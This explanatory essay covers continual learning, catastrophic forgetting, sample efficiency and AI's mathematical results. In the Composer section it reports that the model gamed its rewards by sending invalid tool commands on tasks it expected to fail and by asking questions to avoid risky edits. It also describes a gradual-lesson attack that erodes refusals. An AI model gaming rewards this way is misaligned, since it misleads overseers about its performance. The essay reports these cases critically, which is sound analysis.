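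Akyürek and colleagues saw a similar effect with their puzzles. When they trained one adapter for all 80 instead of one for each, the model solved 22 rather than 29. TTT-Discover specialises the most in a single problem, since its objective favours one extraordinary solution over generally good ones. The lasting product is a proof or a program that people can use, and a model that has made 25,600 attempts at one inequality may be no better at the next.

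To show that a model has gained a skill, researchers would have to keep the changed weights and test whether the model does better, or needs fewer examples, on new problems. Zhang and Li (2026) took a step towards this in *Recursive Self-Editing* with another 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B. In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight candidate edits to itself. A program tested them on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one into the weights if it raised the score. The edited model then wrote the next set.

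The gains on those 500 problems were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points, so the model's edits to itself didn't make it noticeably better at editing. With four answers per problem, a gain of 0.1 points is two more correct answers out of 2,000. Picking the best of eight candidates also favours those that scored well by luck. On 500 separate problems that played no part in the selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. This is some evidence that the improvement lasts beyond a single problem, but all the problems were mathematical, so the scores don't show whether the model got worse at anything else.

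## Why do deployed models not keep learning from experience?

A provider could keep the changed weights after every problem and let the changes build up over months of use, but training a network on something new tends to damage what it learned before. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s, and it still occurs in large language models.

### How one lesson overwrites another

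Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at zero. Task A has the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and task B has the loss (w₁ − 3)². Gradient descent on A raises both weights equally until they reach 1, where A's loss is zero. Training on B then raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because B's loss doesn't depend on w₂. This reduces B's loss to zero but raises A's to 4.

The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. Training on B alone can't reach those weights, because changing w₂ doesn't affect B's loss.

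One way to protect A is to penalise changes to the weights, for example by adding λ(w₁ − 1)² to B's loss. The result depends on the size of λ.

| λ | w₁ after training on B | Loss on B | Loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

A small λ makes the network plastic (good at learning new things), and a large one makes it stable (good at keeping old ones). Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to improve this trade-off by penalizing changes more heavily for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. This helps if the tasks rely on different weights. In this example, both weights matter equally to task A, so the trade-off would be the same.

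### Twenty facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. They trained it on 20 invented facts, one after another, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". Some test questions required the model to use a fact, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

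After learning the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 when the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats. It answered 46% correctly when the data included 24 varied examples of each fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

How the researchers taught the later facts mattered most. In a second experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first fact from about 8% to 46%. Doing so for the first fact made no clear difference.

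The model also hadn't lost the old facts completely. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts that the model had been taught by repetition but could no longer answer any questions about correctly. Training had raised the log-probability of a statement of each fact, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. So some of what looks like forgetting may be a loss of the ability to use a fact.

### Rehearsing old material

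The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. In the two-weight example, alternating steps on A and B brings the weights to (3, −1), where both losses are zero.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested replay on a model with at least 1.4 billion weights, while keeping each weight close enough to its original value that rounding would restore the published file. After five later updates, the model kept 84.8% of what it had learned on the first task with replay, compared with 19.3% without it. In a longer procedure with six tasks, the model kept at least 84.9% of what it had first learned on each.

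These percentages are relative to what the model initially learned, which wasn't much. Its recall scores on the six tasks added up to 2.117, an average of about 0.35 if each score runs from 0 to 1. Its scores also fell on four general tests of its older abilities, by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three of them and by 13.7 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Replay also requires more training as experience accumulates. If every update rehearses all earlier tasks in full, the hundredth update takes 100 times as much training as the first, and the 100 updates together take 5,050 units of training instead of 100. Developers can rehearse a sample instead, but they still have to store old data and choose what to rehearse. *CLaaS* (2026) applies replay to reinforcement learning on experience that a model gathers during use.

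### Changing fewer weights

Another approach is to store new information in weights that little else depends on. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots. The model looks up only a small number of slots for each token. When a new fact arrives, the training algorithm gives every slot the score

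share of lookups for the new fact × log(1,001 / (b + 1)),

where b is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use the slot. It then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, because log 1 = 0, so training leaves it alone however often the new fact uses it.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained a LoRA adapter and 89% when they trained all the weights. This method requires a model with memory slots, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added them to models after pretraining and again found little forgetting.

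The brain seems to divide the work in a similar way. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, explains that the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, gives a network weights that update at different speeds, so that fast weights take in new information immediately and slow ones preserve older knowledge.

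Google tested Hope at sizes from 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and it beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't test whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that it probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said he doubted his design would be enough.

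### Training on the model's own words

Models can also help produce the data for their own updates. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes notes on its implications and trains on those notes. Reinforcement learning then rewards the kinds of notes that lead to the best answers after training.

They tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, by asking it questions about passages it could no longer see.

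| Training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. SEAL worked much better, but as the model learned a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check before each SEAL update, and rejects or shrinks the update if it would cause too much forgetting.

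In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation without a stronger teacher. The teacher is a copy of the same model with a good example answer in its context, while the student sees only the question. This trains into the model's weights what it can already do with an example in its context. The method may cause less forgetting because the teacher behaves much like the original model. By one measure, the teacher's outputs differed from the original model's about half as much as those of a model trained directly on the examples.

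Qwen2.5-7B learned three skills this way, one after another (science questions, using software tools and medical reasoning). It kept the earlier skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged each one when training on the next began. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long, and the researchers acknowledge that some loss of older abilities remains. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a related method also balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO.

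O'Neill and colleagues got a less encouraging result with their 20 facts. After on-policy distillation, the model could answer 27% to 31% of questions about earlier facts, compared with 46% after ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. O'Neill and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter model. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with seven billion and by seven points with 14 billion.

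### When the old answer is out of date

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods for teaching Qwen3-8B to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting values.

One method left the model's weights fixed and repeatedly rewrote its instructions instead, but this didn't prevent forgetting. Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40% while the method tuned the instructions for finance, then fell nearly to its starting level after the method tuned them for biology.

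The researchers also tested whether models could replace old knowledge, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Self-distillation did poorly because its teacher was the model from the previous stage, so training pulled the new model towards its old answers, including those that were now wrong. GRPO was better at replacing outdated facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the rewards. A useful system would have to identify which of its existing knowledge a new fact should change, and a single setting for stability can't do that.

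### One set of weights, many users

Even with a method that never caused forgetting, a provider would have to decide whose experience a model should learn from. If a leading model has five trillion parameters, as Patel estimates, each user's personal copy would take up five terabytes at one byte per parameter. A LoRA adapter with 0.4% as many parameters would take up 20 gigabytes, or 20 petabytes for a million users. Smaller adapters exist, but they can store less information. Separate adapters would also make it harder to process many users' requests together.

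A single shared model avoids these costs, but its users may want different things. If two insurers settle the same kind of dispute differently, training on one firm's files could make the model worse for the other.

A shared model might also reveal one customer's information to another. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, gives a customer's billing record as an example of what a system might retain. Removing a record from a network's weights is harder than deleting it from a database. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found suggest that further training can stop a model from answering questions about a fact without erasing the fact.

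Some users would also try to mislead the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an attacker who asks for a series of harmless chemistry lessons, chosen so that learning from them gradually makes the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Transformer points out that even well-meaning users could make a model forget its original training if the model updated often enough.

### What companies have deployed

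The clearest public example of a language model that keeps learning from use is in the code editor Cursor, whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a system that releases new weights, records which suggestions people accept and uses those records for the next update. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

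0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly learned when to keep quiet.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the system can produce a new version of the model every five hours. In a comparison conducted on real users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

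Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the rewards. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the model sent an invalid command to a software tool, so the model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training.

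Both Cursor systems update one model for many users, though the company says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Google lets business customers fine-tune Gemini with LoRA, but the customer must start each round of training. The leading general-purpose models still get new weights through releases months apart, and chatbots that remember a user use stored notes.

### Testing a model that changes

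Companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing it, then assume the results still apply while people use it. The abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI systems assume a single, unchanging model. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

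A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 versions a year. Cursor runs automatic tests on each version before releasing it, which is possible because all users share it. With a million personal versions, a provider couldn't test each one thoroughly after every update.

Updates can also have unintended effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. More seriously, fine-tuning models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour has made them misbehave in unrelated situations.

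One proposal is to test how a model's behavior might change as it learns. Before release, developers would run copies through many simulated histories, with ordinary and hostile users, and measure how often the copies ended up behaving dangerously. After release, developers would use monitoring systems to try to predict how each copy's behavior would change.

Rare problems would be easy to miss. If one history in 1,000 made a model dangerous, a test of 100 histories would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a million users would produce about 1,000 dangerous copies. It may also be hard to predict how a model will change, because its answers influence what people ask next. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions may have fundamental limits, and want developers to design learning systems that are easier to evaluate.

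### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Patel and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, saw the problem as a major obstacle.

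Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. If regularly improving a product's weights from use is enough, Cursor Tab had already done that in 2025. Good notes and a long context might also be enough for many jobs. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a separate solution.

A more demanding standard is that a deployed model should learn a new skill from one user's corrections and keep it without losing others. By late 2026, public evidence that models could do this was weak. The largest model in the sequential experiments above had eight billion parameters, about 1/600 of Patel's estimate for a leading model, and the tests of skills covered only three tasks in a row. It isn't clear how larger models would do. *CLaaS* cites research in which forgetting got worse as models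 grew, while self-distillation worked better in larger models. A company may have better unpublished results, but by this stricter standard the forecast appears to have been too optimistic.

### Updating often and learning from little

A system that updates continually can still need a lot of data for each update.

| Experiment or product | Series of updates | Training material for each update |
|---|---|---|
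| O'Neill and colleagues | 20 facts | 24 examples of one fact |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 facts | 64 paraphrases of one fact |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | 3 domains | 500 examples |
| Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Up to 25 to 33 million requests |
| Cursor Composer | Up to every five hours | Billions of tokens |

The Tab figure is the number of requests that arrive during one round, at 400 million a day. The first two rows are less wasteful than they look, because each fact began as a single sentence and the other versions restated it. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, a language model wrote the varied examples. A system could therefore learn a fact from one human statement by doing extra computation. Multiplying examples of a skill is harder, because each new example has to be correct as well as different.

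Cursor can update its models so often because a great many people use them for similar work. Jackson and colleagues explain in their account of Composer that users' reactions are a noisy signal, so training needs large batches to make progress. The insurer's 200 unusual disputes a year amount to two million tokens, so it would need 500 years to collect a billion, the low end of "billions". The outcome of a dispute probably gives a model more information than a programmer's reaction to one edit, so the insurer might need far less data than Cursor, but nobody has published a comparable test on work like this.

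## Can data-hungry systems surpass people where data are scarce?

Some tasks lie at a data-scarce frontier, where few examples of good work exist because few people, or none, can do it. Proving a theorem that nobody has proved is one such task, and performing an operation that only three surgeons in the world can perform is another. An insurer with 200 disputes a year can wait for more of them, but waiting helps little with the operation and not at all with the theorem.

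Suppose m examples of work at level q exist. A learner that relies on examples alone needs m to be at least n(q). Above the level of the best person, m is zero, so even a very sample-efficient learner can't get there by copying individuals. It can get a little way by combining them. If three doctors each get 80% of diagnoses right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

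of the time, and a model that learned to give the majority's answer would beat all three. To go much further, it needs some other source of information.

### Three kinds of shortage

In its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, divides data shortages into problems of quantity, quality and coverage, each with different remedies.

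| Shortage | Example | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: too few examples of a kind the developer already has | Measured protein structures | Related data, or examples that a model generates |
| Quality: examples of the skill exist, but none are good enough | Proofs harder than any in print | A checker that picks out the best attempts |
| Coverage: the skill is missing from the data | How a particular factory runs its machines | Transfer from similar work, or an accurate simulator |

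A checker turns attempts into examples. If a model succeeds with probability p, it produces one success in every 1/p attempts on average, and it can train on that success although no person supplied it. The checker has to be very accurate, though. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are really correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

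With f at 1%, that share is 99% when the model succeeds half the time, 50% when it succeeds once in 100 attempts, and 9% when it succeeds once in 1,000. A checker that works well for routine tasks can therefore be unreliable on frontier tasks, where the model rarely succeeds.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematical proofs can be checked almost perfectly, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised all of them. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

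Each model got one attempt per conjecture, without internet access or human help, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof within $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The whole run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

Further attempts with bigger budgets and varied software brought Astra's total to five. One of the additional three was a 1931 problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

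Spending more on repeated attempts didn't help equally with every conjecture. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. If those 56 were equally hard, its chance of solving one in a single attempt would probably be below 2%. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 per conjecture solved, though some of that money was spent on solving the same conjectures again.

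These scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem, which took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise.

OpenAI worked on a larger scale and disclosed less. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation.

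| Result | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Some claimed progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also repaired 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the formalised share was still about 42% in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors,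 possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the intended one. Leech and colleagues noted in October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this difficulty by fixing the statements before the models started. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, didn't match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

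Checking by hand is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Later in October, OpenAI claimed a result on another famous problem and gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

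Even on a cautious reading, data-hungry models have solved problems for which no worked solution existed. But the models had read a great deal of related mathematics, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas. The models therefore lacked examples of the answers but had seen many of the methods. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark also supplies the questions, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (a smaller result that a proof rests on) is often much harder than proving it.

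### Proteins

AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, succeeded with a modest number of direct examples (Jumper et al., *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). Laboratories had measured about 170,000 structures over half a century, and a single structure could take months or years. In a blind test on unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2's median error was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

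Each structure contains a lot of information, which helped make up for the shortage. A protein with 300 amino acids gives the program 44,850 pairwise distances to learn from, though they aren't independent. The designers also built in knowledge of geometry, such as the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape.

AlphaFold got the rest of its information from evolution. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to fit, so the two tend to vary together across related proteins. AlphaFold used these shared changes to work out which parts of a protein touch. Biologists had already collected vast numbers of sequences, which are far cheaper to obtain than structures. AlphaFold's accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences. The researchers also had an early version predict structures for about 350,000 sequences,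 then trained the final program partly on the predictions with the highest confidence.

AlphaFold therefore overcame a shortage of data with help from a closely related field where data were plentiful. A developer who wants to train a model to negotiate mergers has no equivalent of the protein sequence databases, and it is less obvious what knowledge to build into the model.

### Robots and research

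Robots lack records of movement to learn from. A video of someone tying a knot shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Simulators can supply some of the practice. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) trained a four-legged robot's controller in simulation and ran it on the real machine. The robot's motors were hard to simulate from first principles, so the team first had to measure them and train a network to imitate them. Soft or slippery objects are even harder to simulate.

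Forethought suggests filming people at work. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI companies would have about 300 years of experience in that job. That could fill much of the data gap for office work, where the recordings can include every action. For manual work, the system would also have to infer the forces that workers apply. Dreamer 4 learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions from only 100 hours of Minecraft video with the actions labelled, but gripping an object is much more complex than pressing a key.

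Open-ended research needs judgement that no program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out similarly.

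Two rejections are weak evidence, because a system with a 50% chance of acceptance each time would still be rejected twice in a row a quarter of the time, and newer models have come out since. But the pattern fits the three shortages. The internet is full of code, and a computer can test whether code runs, but researchers rarely record why they dropped one experiment and pursued another. Forethought thinks this lack of coverage could delay the automation of AI research itself.

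### Is there anything to practise on?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the data to practise on don't exist for most work, and that better learning can't make up for their absence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would get better at their tests without getting much better at anything else. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but expects it to require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

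He starts from the idea that nobody gets good at most things without practice. As evidence, he cites a company that builds training tasks, where one engineer may spend a week fixing one observed failure in a leading model. If skills transferred widely, developers wouldn't need to add them one at a time. That is a fair inference about reinforcement learning, but the practice can be short. GPT-6 Astra had to play the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 to learn them, but with a good harness it learned most of them in about half as many actions as people took.

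Reed also claims that AI companies lack the data their models would need, though he admits this is partly a guess. Most text about a job describes it or gives advice, so he compares training on it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. Reed asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and suggests that they are in roughly that position for most kinds of work.

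This seems right about data that AI companies can download, but other firms hold many records they have never published. Forethought expects AI companies to buy access to these records, or to train a private model that only the firm supplying the data can use. It concedes that firms currently prefer AI suppliers who promise never to train on their data, and that employees may resist helping to build their own replacements. Access to these records therefore depends more on contracts and trust than on how efficiently AI learns.

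Reed's most important premise is that sample efficiency can't help when there is no relevant data. This is true on the first day of a job, for people as well as AI. A new employee has no examples of the firm's disputes and gets them by starting work. Sample efficiency then determines whether getting enough experience takes weeks or centuries. Reed is right that AI has to go out into the world, but his expectation that this will be slow doesn't follow, except where the results of each action take a long time to appear.

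He anticipates a version of this reply, in which AI systems develop a superb learning method in isolation and learn everything else on arrival. He doubts they could tell a good method from a bad one without varied real problems to test them on.

He argues that simulated practice can't fill the gap either, because a system can't judge success at a task it doesn't understand. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept. The formula for imperfect checkers supports his argument. If graders are that unreliable for software, they will be less reliable for running a restaurant, and even less so for restaurant plans better than any that people have tried. Formal mathematics doesn't have this problem, nor do many engineering tasks where a measurement can determine success.

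Reed's other objection to simulation comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so some of that information doesn't exist until a product is on sale, and no simulator could contain it. But human entrepreneurs don't have it either. A system could surpass them by guessing better before the launch or adjusting faster afterwards. Some entrepreneurs are much better at this than others, so part of the skill must come from something other than the missing data.

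### Past the best human examples

Forethought's essay is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research on a nearly fixed stock of chips and each software improvement speeds up the next. Forethought expects two shortages to slow this process but not stop it.

One limit is the quality of human work. Developers currently improve their data by filtering out bad text, paying experts to demonstrate their work, and building training tasks from software that people have already written. These methods all rely on what people can already do. Once the data are as good as the best human work, AI systems have to produce anything better themselves.

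Forethought thinks data-hungry systems can surpass people where data are scarce, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and verify the answer than to solve it. Reinforcement learning already produces attempts better than any human example. A model can also think for a long time to produce an unusually good answer, then train on that answer until it can produce an equally good one quickly. The Erdős results support this view where a checker exists, but there is much less evidence that the approach works for research judgement.

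The essay's main reason for expecting progress to keep accelerating is that the ceiling makes every later step harder by about the same amount. Suppose successive steps would take 12, 6 and 3 months without the ceiling. If the ceiling makes each step take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

This depends on the handicap staying constant. Let each step normally take r times as long as the last, and let the handicap grow by a factor g per step. The step times then change by a factor of

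r × g,

so progress accelerates only if r × g is below 1. When r is 0.5, the handicap can grow by anything up to 100% per step. When r is 0.9, growth of just over 11% is enough to stop the acceleration. Forethought gives no measurement of g. The handicap might well grow where people have to do the checking, since a 1,147-page proof is harder to judge than an 18-page one. Against that, the essay notes that data in many areas have already come close to the ceiling. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

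### Techniques without a literature

Forethought calls the other slowdown the paradigm tax. Models understand the transformer from millions of human-written posts and tutorials about it and programs that use it. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. They might match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind on the ones AI invents, because people can learn a new idea from far fewer examples.

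Adding a paper about the invention to the next model's training data wouldn't be enough for such an inefficient learner. AI systems would have to write a large and varied literature about it, which would take computation and may teach less well than human writing. Otherwise they would have to avoid promising ideas they couldn't use well, which would also slow progress.

Experiments on learning from documents suggest that the tax will vary a lot from one invention to another. In DiG-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro won almost every game once it had a short description of the rules, so a compact idea may need very little literature. But a new way of training networks may be more like a language than a game, and the explanations in the Kalamang grammar helped much less than its example sentences. Manufactured examples helped in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, but those experiments taught only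 single facts. Weight editing may be an early case of the tax, if Fazl Barez is right that Astra could do it only because people had already published similar experiments.

Forethought gives two reasons why the tax wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. First, each new paradigm starts without a literature, so the tax should be about the same every time. Second, the tax will disappear once models learn well from a few documents. The second reason is stronger because it doesn't need the tax to stay constant, but it assumes that AI systems can improve their own sample efficiency while the tax is making them worse at research. Forethought would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax together more than doubled the length of the explosion. That is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it applies only after AI systems can do AI research about as well as people.

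## Could a breakthrough in sample efficiency cause a sudden jump?

Because today's models learn so inefficiently, developers have had to build enormous data centres and gather tens of trillions of tokens. If somebody found an algorithm that needed far less, those stocks would still be there. Forecasters call such a surplus an overhang, and some argue that it could make progress speed up abruptly:

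1. Large stocks of computing power and data already exist.
2. A better learning algorithm could use them at once, without waiting for new chips or data centres.
3. Capability would then rise faster than past trends, which depended on those stocks growing year by year.

The first step is true. The other two need some arithmetic.

### What a hundredfold gain would buy

If a new algorithm learned as much from one token as current ones learn from 100, D in the Chinchilla law would become 100D, and the data term would shrink by a factor of 100^0.28, or about 3.6 (5.4 with the corrected constants). With the corrected constants, Llama 3 8B's data term would fall from 0.032 to 0.006, but its size term would stay at 0.173, so its total loss would fall by only a little over 1%.

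The developer would do better to train a larger model. Let g be the factor by which the algorithm stretches the data, and c the factor by which it raises the computation per token. A budget of C operations then pays for C / (6cN) tokens, which teach as much as gC / (6cN) tokens do now. With today's methods, that would take a budget of

(g / c) × C.

If g is 100 and c is 1, the algorithm is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the developer would gain a little over three years of growth at once. If g and c are both 100, the developer gains nothing where text is plentiful.

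Fields with few examples are different. Suppose a model needs 20,000 unusual insurance disputes to become competent. A firm that settles 200 a year would take 100 years to accumulate that many. With g at 100, the model needs only 200, or one year's worth. The value of c hardly matters here, because processing 200 files takes little compute even at 100 times the usual amount per file.

A breakthrough might make many fields learnable for AI at the same time. If the number of usable examples per field ranged from 100 to 10 million, with equally many fields in each tenfold band, cutting the number a learner needs from a million to 10,000 would raise the share of fields it could learn from 20% to 60%. Nobody has measured the real distribution, but a gain that looks modest on a graph of loss could still greatly widen the range of work that AI can do.

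### From irrelevant to superintelligent

Byrnes expects the most extreme kind of jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become general enough to do things like found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks superintelligence will come from an undiscovered algorithm that resembles the brain's. As evidence that such an algorithm exists, he points to the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units of much the same design. People used it to invent farming, science and rockets, though it evolved for none of them.

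Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could learn to think at human level and speed on roughly one gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the computation that language models were using in 2022. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train. A card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 68 days for a thousandth of that, and five cards would need two weeks, which is about how long Byrnes expects a training run to take. His estimates are therefore consistent with each other, but that doesn't show they are correct.

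He also thinks that once the new kind of system stops seeming irrelevant, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. Language models became useful early because they imitated human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so he thinks most of the difficulty comes before it can do anything that language models can't. After that, developers could add neurons, run the system faster and make more copies of it. None of this would require the system to improve itself.

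One objection, in the style of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that progress would be smooth because developers would use those easy additions earlier to make up for a weaker algorithm. Byrnes answers that smooth progress needs a bottleneck that lets the system become impressive but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. His answer is a reasonable challenge to his critics, but it is weak evidence for such a narrow range because nobody knows what the algorithm is.

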